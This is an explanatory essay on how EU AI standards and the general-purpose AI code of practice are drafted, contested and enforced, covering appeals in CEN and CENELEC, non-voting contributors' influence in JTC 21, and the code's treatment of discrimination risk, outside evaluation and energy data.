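An appeal can delay a standard, which matters more when the other side has a deadline. An appellant in CEN or CENELEC may wait three months before lodging an appeal, and the boards may take another three to decide. Six months is a long time for a standard that companies need before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, so a committee that expects an appeal has a reason to settle the matter while it is still drafting.

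But a company that would prefer no standard could use the same delay if it persuaded a national body to appeal. The short deadlines, the burden of proof and the rule that work continues all limit such obstruction, but they also hinder honest appellants, who may need months to find out what a committee did in private. A better rule would usually let work continue but allow the boards to suspend a clause that threatens fundamental rights, on the same evidence they now require for safety.

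An objection can also force a board to give its reasons. If the board explains why it rejected an argument, a government can use the explanation in an Article 11 objection, and journalists can test it. This works best when the explanation is public. In CEN and CENELEC, an Opinion may get a careful reply, but the people the Opinion was meant to protect may never see it.

Objecting places a considerable burden on the objector. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, and by CEN's count it participates in 58 of CEN's groups and governing bodies. When its staff document a breach of procedure, they have less time to improve drafts. ETUC also risks damaging its relationship with the experts whose decision it challenges, and those experts will be considering its next comment. CEN-CENELEC encourages the organisations to present their Opinions "in a sensitive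 and constructive way", which is sensible advice but also reflects their need for the goodwill of the people they criticise.

EFF could resign and still continue its campaign in the courts and legislatures. If ETUC left, it would lose its observer's seat and its right to appoint experts to JTC 21, so its threat to leave would be much less credible.

Forms of objection that take less effort are used far more often. Experts filed hundreds of reconsideration requests on the risk management draft, for example. These requests come close to being formal objections, but people outside the working group cannot file them. For an organisation with an expert in the group, they usually work better than an appeal, which is most useful when the committee has refused to follow its own rules.

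### Objections to AI standards in 2025 and 2026

No formal appeal, Opinion or Article 11 objection on an AI standard appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. Some may exist unpublished, since CEN does not break down its 57 Opinions by subject, and ANEC and ETUC were both active in JTC 21 while EN 18286 went through its enquiry and formal vote.

The nearest thing to an appeal was a letter from the leaders of several AI standards projects opposing the October 2025 measures. According to MLex, they argued that using small drafting groups broke CEN and CENELEC's internal rules, which is the ground the appeal policy requires. But the policy gives project leaders no right of appeal, so a national body or partner organisation would have had to lodge an appeal by mid-January 2026.

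The experts' protests led to the chair's implementation plan, but ETUC did not report any change to the measures. The leaders had leverage that an outside critic making the same argument would have lacked, because CEN and CENELEC needed them to finish the standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group with no standing to appeal, bypassed the standards bodies and complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission. The Commission is an EU institution, so it has to answer the Ombudsman's questions. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the group was concerned about secrecy over the members of JTC 21, the interests they represent and the minutes of their meetings.

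This complaint led to the European Ombudsman's inquiry. The Ombudsman cannot overrule the Commission or change a standard, but the inquiry put the Commission's view of its responsibilities on the public record. In April 2026, the Ombudsman wrote that important issues remained, especially over transparency.

Member states and Parliament have been able to challenge the citation of EN 18286 since October 2026, but a quality management standard contains few precise requirements to dispute. They are more likely to object to the drafts on risk management and bias, where a government could argue that a particular test or criterion falls short of the Act.

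## How contributors without a vote gain influence

ETUC has no vote in JTC 21 and would struggle to win an appeal, but its experts can join a working group and write sentences that end up in a European standard. Influence here means a change in the text that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose clause 9.4 of EN 18286 had contained the words "including complaints from affected persons". The applicants' lawyer could claim influence only if the working group would have left those words out without her. If two national bodies had asked for the same words, she would probably have made no difference.

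Outsiders can rarely check such a claim. They would need the drafts from before and after the change, the competing proposals, and the names of the people who made them. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents inside the committees. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A code of conduct also has a rule against participants revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they pass on information from outside the official minutes. Influence that keeps something out of a standard is even harder to trace, because it leaves no text in the standard.

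Publication dates can also mislead about who influenced whom. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (2026) describes how the phrase "trustworthy AI" spread after an EU expert group promoted it in 2019, and includes a 2020 ISO and IEC report on trustworthiness among its examples. ISO and IEC documents usually take years to write, so work on the report may well have begun before the expert group published anything, even though the dates suggest that Brussels set the vocabulary.

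For most of the cases below, the public record shows access and effort. It shows a changed text in only a few.

### Liaison categories and what they permit

An outside organisation's formal status determines what it may do in a committee. The table covers organisations without a vote and combines the current ISO/IEC Directives with the European rules in CEN-CENELEC's *The concept of Cooperation with European Organizations and other stakeholders* (2021).

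| Status | Who can have it | What it permits | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC category A | Non-profit membership bodies that cover the world or a broad region | Attend committee meetings, comment, propose new standards, and appoint experts who may lead a working group or a project | Needs approval from each committee |
| ISO/IEC category B | Intergovernmental organisations | Read documents, observe meetings and comment | Cannot propose standards or appoint experts |
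| ISO/IEC category C | Non-profit bodies with relevant expertise | Take a full part in one working group | Cannot lead a group or project, and attends the committee only by invitation |
| European partner organisation | Broad European bodies, including the Annex III organisations | Observe committees and technical boards, draft in working groups, propose documents, and appeal | May appeal only about work it contributed to |
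| European liaison organisation | European associations, company consortia and EU-funded research projects | Observe a committee, draft in its working groups and propose documents | Has no seat at the technical boards |
| European Counsellor | Officials of the Commission and of EFTA, a four-country trade association | Observe committees and technical boards, and join working groups as experts | Open only to these two institutions |

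Category A is by far the most valuable ISO and IEC liaison category, because organisations that hold it can start a project and lead it. Under the Directives, committees are also to treat liaison organisations' comments like those of national bodies, and to seek the liaison organisations' "full and, if possible, formal backing" for documents that interest them. But withholding that backing does not automatically count as sustained opposition.

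Joining a standards committee is harder internationally than in Europe. The Annex III organisations may join any CEN or CENELEC committee, whereas ISO and IEC require approval from two-thirds of the participating members who vote. ECOS's *Mapping, analysis and recommendations for greater civil society inclusion in standardisation* (2025) reports that some ISO and IEC committees have rejected ECOS, ETUC and SBS. ISO and IEC rules also set no deadline for putting an application to a vote, so an applicant can miss the comment period while it waits.

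Exclusion from ISO and IEC also weakens these organisations in Europe, because JTC 21 takes many of its texts from SC 42. According to ETUC, most of the 11 documents that JTC 21 had published by May 2025 came from ISO and IEC. When SC 42 leads a project, ETUC can comment during the European enquiry, but without liaison status it cannot attend the ISO and IEC meetings that deal with the comments, so it has to rely on someone else there to defend its proposals.

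### Writing the first draft

A group that starts from an existing text usually keeps discussing that text. Anyone who wants a different structure has to persuade the others to discard work, while people who like the structure need only stay silent. Anything that nobody notices or objects to stays in. Partner and liaison organisations can gain this advantage by supplying the starting text, because CEN and CENELEC let them propose documents for conversion into European ones.

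The best-documented AI case comes from ETSI, the telecoms standards body, whose EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The requirements address threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, which the UK government wrote and consulted on worldwide in 2024. ETSI published a technical specification on the same subject, TS 104 223, and in December 2025 issued the European Standard, which builds on both the code and the specification. The standard also draws on guidelines from British and American security agencies.

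This is good evidence of influence because the sequence of public documents leads from a government text to a standard. ETSI might have written something about AI security anyway, but hardly the same document. The 2024 consultation probably helped too, since it gave companies and foreign agencies a chance to raise objections before ETSI took over the subject.

The UK government then lost control of the text it had written. techUK, a trade association for British technology firms, reports that the government will update its code to match the ETSI standard. The standard is also not covered by the Commission's request for AI Act standards, which went only to CEN and CENELEC. JTC 21's cybersecurity group works with its counterpart at ETSI but does not have to adopt any of the standard's requirements.

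The UK government is also an unusual outsider. ETSI admits public bodies as members, so a government department can have a vote on a technical specification, but not on a European Standard, which national standards bodies approve. Few charities could afford to write a complete security code and consult on it internationally before submitting it to a committee.

### Holding the chair or the pen

SBS, which represents small firms, has no vote in JTC 21 but provides the convenor, or chair, of the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A convenor can affect which comments the group discusses first and how long it spends on them. This matters more when time is short, and ETUC reported that the calendar JTC 21 presented in November 2025 sets a strict time limit for each round of comment resolution. A convenor from SBS could at least make sure the group reaches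 the comments about the burden on small firms before time runs out.

No public record shows whether SBS has used its position this way or links a particular clause to its role. Convenors also have to limit their own advocacy. The ISO/IEC Directives, which apply to SC 42, require convenors, project leaders and editors to set aside any national position, and require editors to follow the group's instructions. JTC 21 works under separate rules, but a convenor anywhere who openly favours one side will soon lose the group's trust. An ordinary expert from SBS may therefore be freer to argue for small firms than the SBS convenor is.

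Editors have more direct power because they put vague agreements into specific words. They also write the first answer to each comment, which stands unless someone contests it. Civil society groups therefore have good reason to speak to an editor early. In April 2025, JTC 21's inclusiveness group and the AI Standards Hub, a British centre for AI standards, held an invitation-only workshop where the editors of the risk management standard explained its structure to civil society groups and heard their views. ETUC reported on the workshop but did not mention any resulting changes.

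JTC 21 set up its inclusiveness group in January 2023 at the suggestion of SBS and ETUC, and ETUC has led it since. ANEC, the consumer organisation, now provides a co-chair, and Commission officials and a few industry representatives attend the monthly meetings. The group has surveyed JTC 21's experts, proposed ways to widen participation, and published a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. CEN and CENELEC cite the newsletter as evidence of their openness, so ETUC has probably changed what outsiders can learn about the process. This influence is useful, but it affects who joins the discussion more than it affects the text of the standards.

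Decisions made at a higher level can weaken all these positions. The October 2025 measures took control of six drafts away from the working groups, and convenors could not veto that decision.

### The Commission's control over citation

Five of the Commission's seven observers in JTC 21 work in the part of its AI Office that supervises how the AI Act is applied. The observers cannot vote, but they have far more leverage than other non-voters because the Commission later decides whether to cite the finished standard.

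Experts have to consider the European Commission's reaction long before it makes a decision. If an official remarks that a draft on human oversight leaves too much to the provider, a working group that ignores the remark may spend another year on a standard that nobody can use to show compliance. The group could ignore the same remark from Equinet, the network of equality bodies, without that risk. The Commission says its observers spot problems early that would otherwise have led to rejection or further revision. The clearest example is the cybersecurity standard, which was redrafted after the Commission's review.

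The Commission insists that its officials do not take part in drafting, although CEN and CENELEC's rules would allow them to, since European Counsellors sit in working groups as experts. Staying out of drafting may make little difference in practice. If an official tells a group which sentences will fail the assessment and what the law requires in their place, the group has little left to decide, even if someone else writes the new version.

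To find out how these officials behave in meetings, Hennessy and Mügge interviewed ten people off the record between October 2024 and March 2025. One Commission policymaker said that knowledge and substance win arguments in standard-setting, not political pressure. Two experts from JTC 21 indicated that officials had intervened when drafts in JTC 21 and SC 42 did not fit the AI Act. Hennessy and Mügge considered this evidence too thin and left the tactic marked as "not observed" in their summary.

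The policymaker's account is probably sincere but incomplete. An official may well win arguments by knowing the law better than the engineers do. But in arguments about what the Commission will accept, the engineers also know that the official's institution decides who is right.

The Commission holds a category A liaison in SC 42, the worldwide committee. Its leverage there is weaker because members such as the United States and China do not need a European citation. They may still want to accommodate the Commission if they hope Europe will adopt the text.

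Even in JTC 21, the Commission can refuse a draft but cannot make the committee produce a better one on time. As long as the Commission has no plans to write its own common specifications, it needs the committee nearly as much as the committee needs its approval. A group that is late and short of staff can reasonably hope that officials will accept an adequate text instead of waiting for a perfect one.

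### Scarce expertise and AI safety groups

A working group that lacks specialists will often take usable text from whoever offers it. JTC 21 has lacked specialists for much of its work on the AI Act. In *Lauriane Aufrant*, a profile for an EU-funded programme that supports standards experts, Aufrant writes that the pool of experts seems too small for the Commission's request. Her proposals cover logging, risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, which different specialists would normally handle. In December 2025, ETUC was still asking in its newsletter for more contributions to the draft on datasets.

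This gives an opening to AI safety organisations, which have few members but know a lot about how advanced models fail. SaferAI, a non-profit, has used it. Its head of standardisation, James Gealy, works with both JTC 21 and SC 42, particularly on the risk management standard, according to his profile on the OECD's AI policy site. His fifteen years in the space industry included testing spacecraft and training satellite operators. People with that background are used to asking how a system could fail before anyone switches it on, which is much of what a risk management standard has to make AI companies do.

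No public document links any clause to SaferAI, so it is unknown how much of the group's work survived. The same is true of the AI Standards Lab, another non-profit that drafts material for standards committees.

Expert contributions can drop out of a standard, as those to a proposed risk catalogue did. In May 2025, the working group on risk management was focusing partly on the catalogue. By December it had set the contributions aside to finish the main standard sooner, according to ETUC, and it planned to start a separate catalogue project in 2026 that would build on them. ETUC does not name the contributors, so the work may not have been SaferAI's.

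Safety researchers have more to add to a catalogue of threats than to other kinds of text. A standard can require a provider to "identify foreseeable risks", but a provider that has never heard of data poisoning will not look for it. Listing it in a catalogue makes it harder to overlook. If the catalogue arrives a year or two after the standard, providers will already have built their procedures around their own lists. The working group's decision is still understandable, because arguing over every entry could have delayed the standard that companies were waiting for.

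Expertise gives influence only while the committee thinks the standard needs to cover the subject. When a deadline approaches, committee members tend to drop the parts of the standard that the law does not strictly require, and an expert without a vote cannot stop them.

### Entry through a national body or a consortium

An organisation that lacks liaison status can often join a national standards body instead. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, joined the British body, BSI, in March 2026. Its staff now take part in European and international AI standards work as UK experts.

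In JTC 21, WITNESS has proposed definitions and evaluation methods for watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-generated content) in the standards on computer vision. It has also tried to add provenance, a record of where an image came from and what has happened to it since. It wants people to be able to remove personal information from these records. This could matter a great deal to someone who films police violence, because a record that proves the video is genuine could also identify them.

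WITNESS can also gain influence through C2PA, the coalition that develops a format for provenance records. It chairs the task force that examines how people could misuse the specification and what harm it could cause. This role lets WITNESS see the design early and propose fixes before companies build products around it. But the rest of the coalition can still decline to prevent a harm the task force describes. WITNESS has published its roles and proposals, but not a list of the wording that others adopted.

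ANEC is trying to work through several national bodies at once. In 2025 it set up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries and trained them to join their national mirror committees. It also planned for them to help its specialists write comments for use at national level. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* also mentions a fundamental rights checklist that civil society groups can use when commenting on drafts.

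As an observer, ANEC has no vote in JTC 21, but if its experts persuade five mirror committees to support the same change, five voting members will ask for it. If the working group then ignores the comment, it risks five negative votes. The task force includes people from Germany, Italy and Spain, which have a large share of the European vote because of their populations.

A national delegation has to present the agreed national position, so an expert who takes this route and loses the argument at home may hear her own delegation argue against her in JTC 21. In a working group she serves in a personal capacity and can still make her case, but she cannot claim her country's support. An organisation with liaison status avoids this problem because it speaks for its own members.

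### Pressure from the press, courts and legislators

People outside the committees can also make themselves harder to ignore. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, went to the press first. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) argued that companies were writing the rules for their own AI products and used the American software company Oracle as an example. The Commission answered the group's written questions on 8 January 2025 and met two of its representatives a week later. In May the group sent the Commission a legal paper that argued for greater transparency and asked for documents about JTC 21. It later complained to the European Ombudsman.

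The campaign made senior officials explain in public how they supervised the standards, but no clause in an AI standard is known to have changed because of it. Outside pressure usually affects procedure rather than the text of a standard. A campaign can demand better protection for rejected job applicants, but someone inside the committee still has to write that protection into clause 9.4.

Court cases can have effects that nobody involved was seeking. James Elliott Construction wanted compensation for cracked floors, and its case led the EU's highest court to stress the European Commission's control over harmonised standards. The Commission says it responded with a new template for standardisation requests, guidance for the officials who check finished standards, and closer oversight of drafting. It also attributes its handbook on standardisation to the ruling, apparently wrongly, since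 the edition it cites dates from 2015, the year before the judgment.

Legislators can go further and change who decides. The Commission complained in 2022 that ETSI's rules gave some multinational companies more votes than the bodies that represent all stakeholders. Later that year, the EU amended its regulation on standardisation so that only national standards bodies decide on standards the Commission requests. The amendment reduced the companies' formal power at ETSI, but their employees can still draft standards and join the national bodies that now decide.

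The AI standardisation request shows a milder form of political pressure. Hennessy and Mügge report that the Commission saw a "new challenge" in the prospect of private organisations deciding questions of fundamental rights. The Commission therefore wrote strong references to inclusiveness and fundamental rights expertise into the request. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved small firms and societal groups. A consumer expert excluded from a meeting can cite that duty, which is more useful than a general appeal to fairness.

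### The consultant and the civil society expert

Participants without a vote can differ greatly in influence. A national body might appoint a consultant to a working group on bias, where he drafts the section on testing while one of his clients sells hiring software. He has no vote on adoption, so he is formally in the same position as an expert from ETUC. But if his choice of fairness measure stays in the final standard, he will have influenced it more than most of the countries that vote on it. Other experts may not know about the client, because the platform shows only his national body.

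The consultant's client may also have employees on several mirror committees, which decide how their countries vote. Neither the consultant nor the client casts a vote in JTC 21, but together they could help write the text and get it approved. A rule that publicly identified everyone without a vote would cover the consultant, but it would reveal little unless it also named his clients.

Suppose a civil society expert becomes one of 15 members of a mirror committee that settles its position by majority vote. If the other 14 split evenly over a draft, she decides her country's vote. On most drafts her vote will change nothing, and her country is only one of 34. She is still a non-voting contributor in the sense used here, because the vote on adoption itself belongs to the national body.

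She is still in a stronger position than a member of the public who sends in a comment. She can read the drafts, question the people who oppose her and offer a compromise before the committee decides. If the committee works by consensus, it also has to deal with her objection even when the other 14 disagree. The consultant will probably affect the wording more, while she has a better chance of affecting whether her country accepts it. Which of them matters more depends on the stage of the work and how closely divided the countries are.

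### Companies in the same channels

Well-funded interests can use all of these channels, often several at once. ISO and IEC admit only non-profit organisations as liaisons, but their rules list manufacturers' associations and industrial consortia as examples. CEN and CENELEC accept consortia of companies directly. A large AI company could therefore join a trade association with liaison status, place employees in several national bodies, offer a first draft based on its own product and lobby the Commission about the result.

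The European Commission argues that industry should have a central role because the work needs technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards. This is reasonable, since developers should help write a test for medical software. But the need for technical knowledge also means that the committee's shortage of experts favours companies more than charities. A group that needs help with dataset testing will welcome an engineer whose employer runs such tests every day, and the employer's usual method may become the standard method because it is ready to use.

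Cost adds to the imbalance. ECOS points out that companies can recover the expense of standards work through sales, while unions and consumer groups have no product to sell and depend on outside funding. Non-profit groups therefore have their best chance of influence on subjects where they know something that companies have overlooked. For instance, WITNESS has found that deepfake detectors that do well in controlled tests fail on compressed and re-shared footage. A working group choosing an evaluation method has a practical reason to consider that finding, even if it comes from a group without a vote.

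## A rulebook written without a vote: the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

A company that uses every channel into JTC 21 still needs national standards bodies to vote for the result. The European Union held no such vote on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is its rulebook for the most capable AI models. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. The software that ranked the job applicant near the bottom may well run on one. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part and thirteen experts wrote the text, but no participant had a vote on adopting it.

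Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are law. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the code sets out how a company can fulfil them.

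### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, convened the process. In the summer of 2024 it invited applications from people who wanted to take part and, separately, from experts who wanted to lead the drafting. The Office chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, looking for expertise and independence from the companies, and participants could not elect or remove a chair. The thirteen included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

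In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) describe four working groups that drew on industry, civil society and academia. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, and together produced the chapter on safety and security.

The work started with an online plenary on 30 September 2024. The chairs then published a draft, participants commented in writing and in meetings, and the chairs wrote the next version.

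| Date | Text | Some of what it contained |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | Six kinds of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | Performance indicators for measuring whether a company keeps its commitments |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | No indicators; discrimination on a list of risks for "potential consideration" |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | Four risks that companies must always assess, and a duty to look for others |

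The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies that make the models. Article 56 of the Act gave them some basis for this, since it allows the AI Office to invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process".

An IETF chair who declares rough consensus has to show that the group answered the objections, and anyone can appeal. The chairs of the code did not need even rough consensus, and participants could not appeal the chairs' decisions. In exchange, the process was fast, although the code came out about two months after the May 2025 due date given by the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. By then, JTC 21 had been working on the Commission's first request for more than two years and had not yet sent EN 18286 to public enquiry.

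### Discrimination and the list of systemic risks

Companies that sign the safety chapter must work through a list of systemic risks, so a risk left off the list may get no attention. The code's first draft listed large-scale discrimination alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. By the third draft, discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights were on a separate list that companies could choose to consider.

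The drafters left fundamental rights off the main list. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, their reason was that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer knows nothing about, so the company that builds an application should be responsible if the application infringes rights. Human rights groups called this a "downgrading" of fundamental rights.

The drafters' argument works well when the harm comes from the application, but less well when it comes from the model. A vendor that tells its hiring software to favour applicants without career breaks should answer for the result. If 50 vendors instead build hiring software on one model that rates women's CVs slightly lower than men's, each can test its own product, but only the model's developer can examine the training data or correct the model for all 50. The critics could also point to the Act's definition of systemic risk,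 which expressly includes effects on fundamental rights.

The final code is a compromise. Companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also draw up their own list of other possible systemic risks, using a broad set of factors such as whether a risk grows with the model's capabilities. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* also quotes him as saying that model providers had "obtained important concessions".

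A developer therefore has to ask whether its model could discriminate on a large scale, but it has some freedom to conclude that the risk is not systemic. The extent of that freedom depends on the AI Office. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory risks. This suggests that officials expect companies to take the second step seriously, although a decision against a company that skipped it would be much stronger evidence.

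### Indicators, outside evaluators and incident reports

The chairs removed the performance indicators in March 2025. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting" commitments instead and that nobody should expect indicators in the final version. An indicator might have been the share of known security flaws that a company fixed within 30 days (an invented example). A poor number could have embarrassed a company, and outsiders could have compared companies if the numbers were public. A report lets a company explain its circumstances, which is fairer when companies differ a lot, but readers must know the subject well enough to spot what is missing.

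The rules on outside evaluation changed less visibly. The third draft asked companies to obtain independent external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before putting a model on the market. The final chapter narrows this to independent external evaluations of the model. An evaluator who only tests the model might find that it helps a user plan a cyberattack, but would not necessarily judge whether the company's safeguards and staffing are good enough to release it anyway.

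The final version also has two exceptions. A company can do without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is sensible while few evaluators exist, but a company has some influence over whether it finds them, since it sets the fee, the schedule and the amount of access.

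On incident reporting, the code is more demanding than a reader of the Act might expect. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code turns this into deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model
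- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

Fundamental rights therefore come up again at the reporting stage. If one of the 50 vendors discovers that the model itself caused unlawful discrimination, the developer may have to report the incident even if it left discrimination off its list of risks. Reporting helps less than an assessment before release, because the software has already turned people down by the time a report is made.

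The drafts do not name the participants who asked for each change, so outsiders can see what changed between versions but can only guess whose comments led to it. The chairs explained their main decisions when they published a draft. JTC 21 at least records an answer to every enquiry comment, though the public cannot see it.

### Complaints about access and about overreach

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated the drafting through interviews and lobbying papers. According to Euronews (2025), they concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. Much of their complaint concerned the workshops for providers, where a company could explain directly to a chair why a measure would not work, while a civil society group competed for attention with hundreds of other participants.

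The groups then complained to the European Ombudsman, alleging that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The concern is reasonable even though the thirteen experts wrote the text, because whoever organises the meetings and summarises the comments can affect what a busy chair reads first.

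In a further complaint ten days before publication, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end. Access at that stage is particularly valuable because other participants have no later draft on which to respond to the companies' requests.

Companies thought the code was too strict. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. After the code was published, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said its measures went far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

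In a statement that the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces with the safety chapter, the chairs describe the chapter as a voluntary tool that specifies "a way of complying" with some of the Act's obligations. A company that thinks a measure goes too far can therefore comply in another way. This is a good answer to the charge that the code adds legal duties, but it is less convincing in practice if officials judge every company by the code, as they seem to have done since.

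The best defence of the provider workshops is that a chair who wants to require outside evaluation needs to know how long it takes and what access it requires, and the companies know this best. The wording of Article 56 also supports giving providers a special role. But neither reason explains why the other participants could not read a full record of what the companies said. With such a record, an academic could have pointed out that a measure one company called impossible was already routine at another.

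The evidence for unequal access is stronger than the evidence for its effects. After Meta complained, several changes in the third draft went in the direction it wanted, but the chairs gave a separate reason for the change on fundamental rights and may have believed it. Meta still refused to sign, even though the text was milder than the one it had attacked.

### The Commission's approval and the companies' signatures

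Two decisions took the place of a vote. First, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the code and confirmed on 1 August 2025 that it was adequate. Second, each company decided whether to sign.

Official approval gives the code some of the democratic authority that the thirteen experts lacked, since governments and the Commission answer to voters, though distantly. The Act also allows the Commission to impose common rules if a code is late or inadequate, so companies that disliked a draft had to consider that those rules might be worse.

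The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It had criticised the copyright provisions as overreach. Neither Meta nor any of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

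There is no deadline for signing the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that providers who do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, while signatories benefit from greater trust. Signing brings a smaller legal benefit than following a cited standard, which carries a presumption of conformity. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

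Because companies are free to refuse the code, they can influence its text long before anyone signs. The chairs knew while drafting that it would be a political failure for the Commission if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rejected the code, so they had good reason to consider whether the main companies would accept each measure. Civil society groups such as ETUC could denounce the code, but they had no comparable threat because they were not being asked to sign it.

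The companies therefore had something close to a veto as a group, but much less power individually. The code survived Meta's refusal to sign because most of Meta's competitors signed. Refusing also takes more work, since the company has to build and defend its own method of complying. This limits what companies can demand, but it doesn't give the people affected comparable influence.

The split into chapters had a similar effect. xAI could reject the copyright provisions and still accept the safety ones, so the EU kept xAI's safety commitments despite the dispute over copyright. But the code does less for writers whose books xAI used for training than for those whose books Mistral used. A European standard, by contrast, passes or fails as a whole, so the same text applies to everyone who claims to follow it.

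### The exemption for energy data

A dispute over electricity shows how hard it is to correct the code once the chairs have finished writing it. The Act requires providers to document how much energy a model consumes. Providers that don't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources they used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The Green Software Foundation says the code lets a provider claim an exemption if it lacks "critical information" from its supplier of computing power or hardware.

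The difference matters because many developers rent their computing power. A developer that trained a model on rented chips would normally know how many it used and for how long, so under the Act's rule it could at least roughly estimate the energy consumed. The exemption might let it omit the figure because the cloud company had not supplied the exact consumption.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, noticed the problem at once. *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Lagodinsky asked the Commission in July 2025 to fix it during the adequacy assessment. The Commission approved the code with the exemption in place.

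In October Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman. The Commission had replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to clarify that position and to explain how it would decide whether to approve the code through an implementing act, a legal measure that would give the code general validity across the EU.

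On the Commission's view, officials have less control over the details of a code than of a harmonised standard. With the standard on earth-moving machinery, the Commission could remove the legal benefit from a single clause. With the code, its only formal response to a bad clause would have been to reject the whole text, weeks after it had appeared and just before the legal duties started. Few officials would do that over a problem with an energy form. The Commission had chosen the drafters and convened the process, so it could have raised the problem with them earlier, but nothing obliged it to.

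The inquiry ended on 8 October 2026. In *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), the European Ombudsman urged the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy data. Any change to the code still depends on the Commission. Lagodinsky, who helped pass the law, made a specific, well-founded objection that the exemption conflicted with its text, but the exemption was still there more than a year later. A member of the public making the same objection would be unlikely to have got as far.

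### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the Office.

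In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler draws on his work representing model providers to conclude that the Office now expects companies either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the voluntary code written by thirteen unelected experts works much like a general rule, because it also sets the standard for companies that refused to sign it. Meta can choose a different method, but it will probably have to show that the method achieves what the code's measures would have.

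The requests also give the code's wording on external evaluation some practical effect, because a company that claims it could not find a qualified evaluator may now have to prove to the Office that it looked.

It is still unclear how the Office will treat companies that fall short. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing the replies, had not named the companies, and had not established a breach by any of them. Without the names, outsiders cannot tell whether signatories get gentler treatment. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, so some of the best-known ones are not yet a fair test of how the Office treats companies that fall short.

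Meanwhile the AI Office and the signatories are working out what the code means in detail through a Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. The Office explained that the monitoring the code requires after a model's release can include analysis of how people actually use the model. It also said companies may rely on the clauses about marginal risk (the danger a model adds) only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

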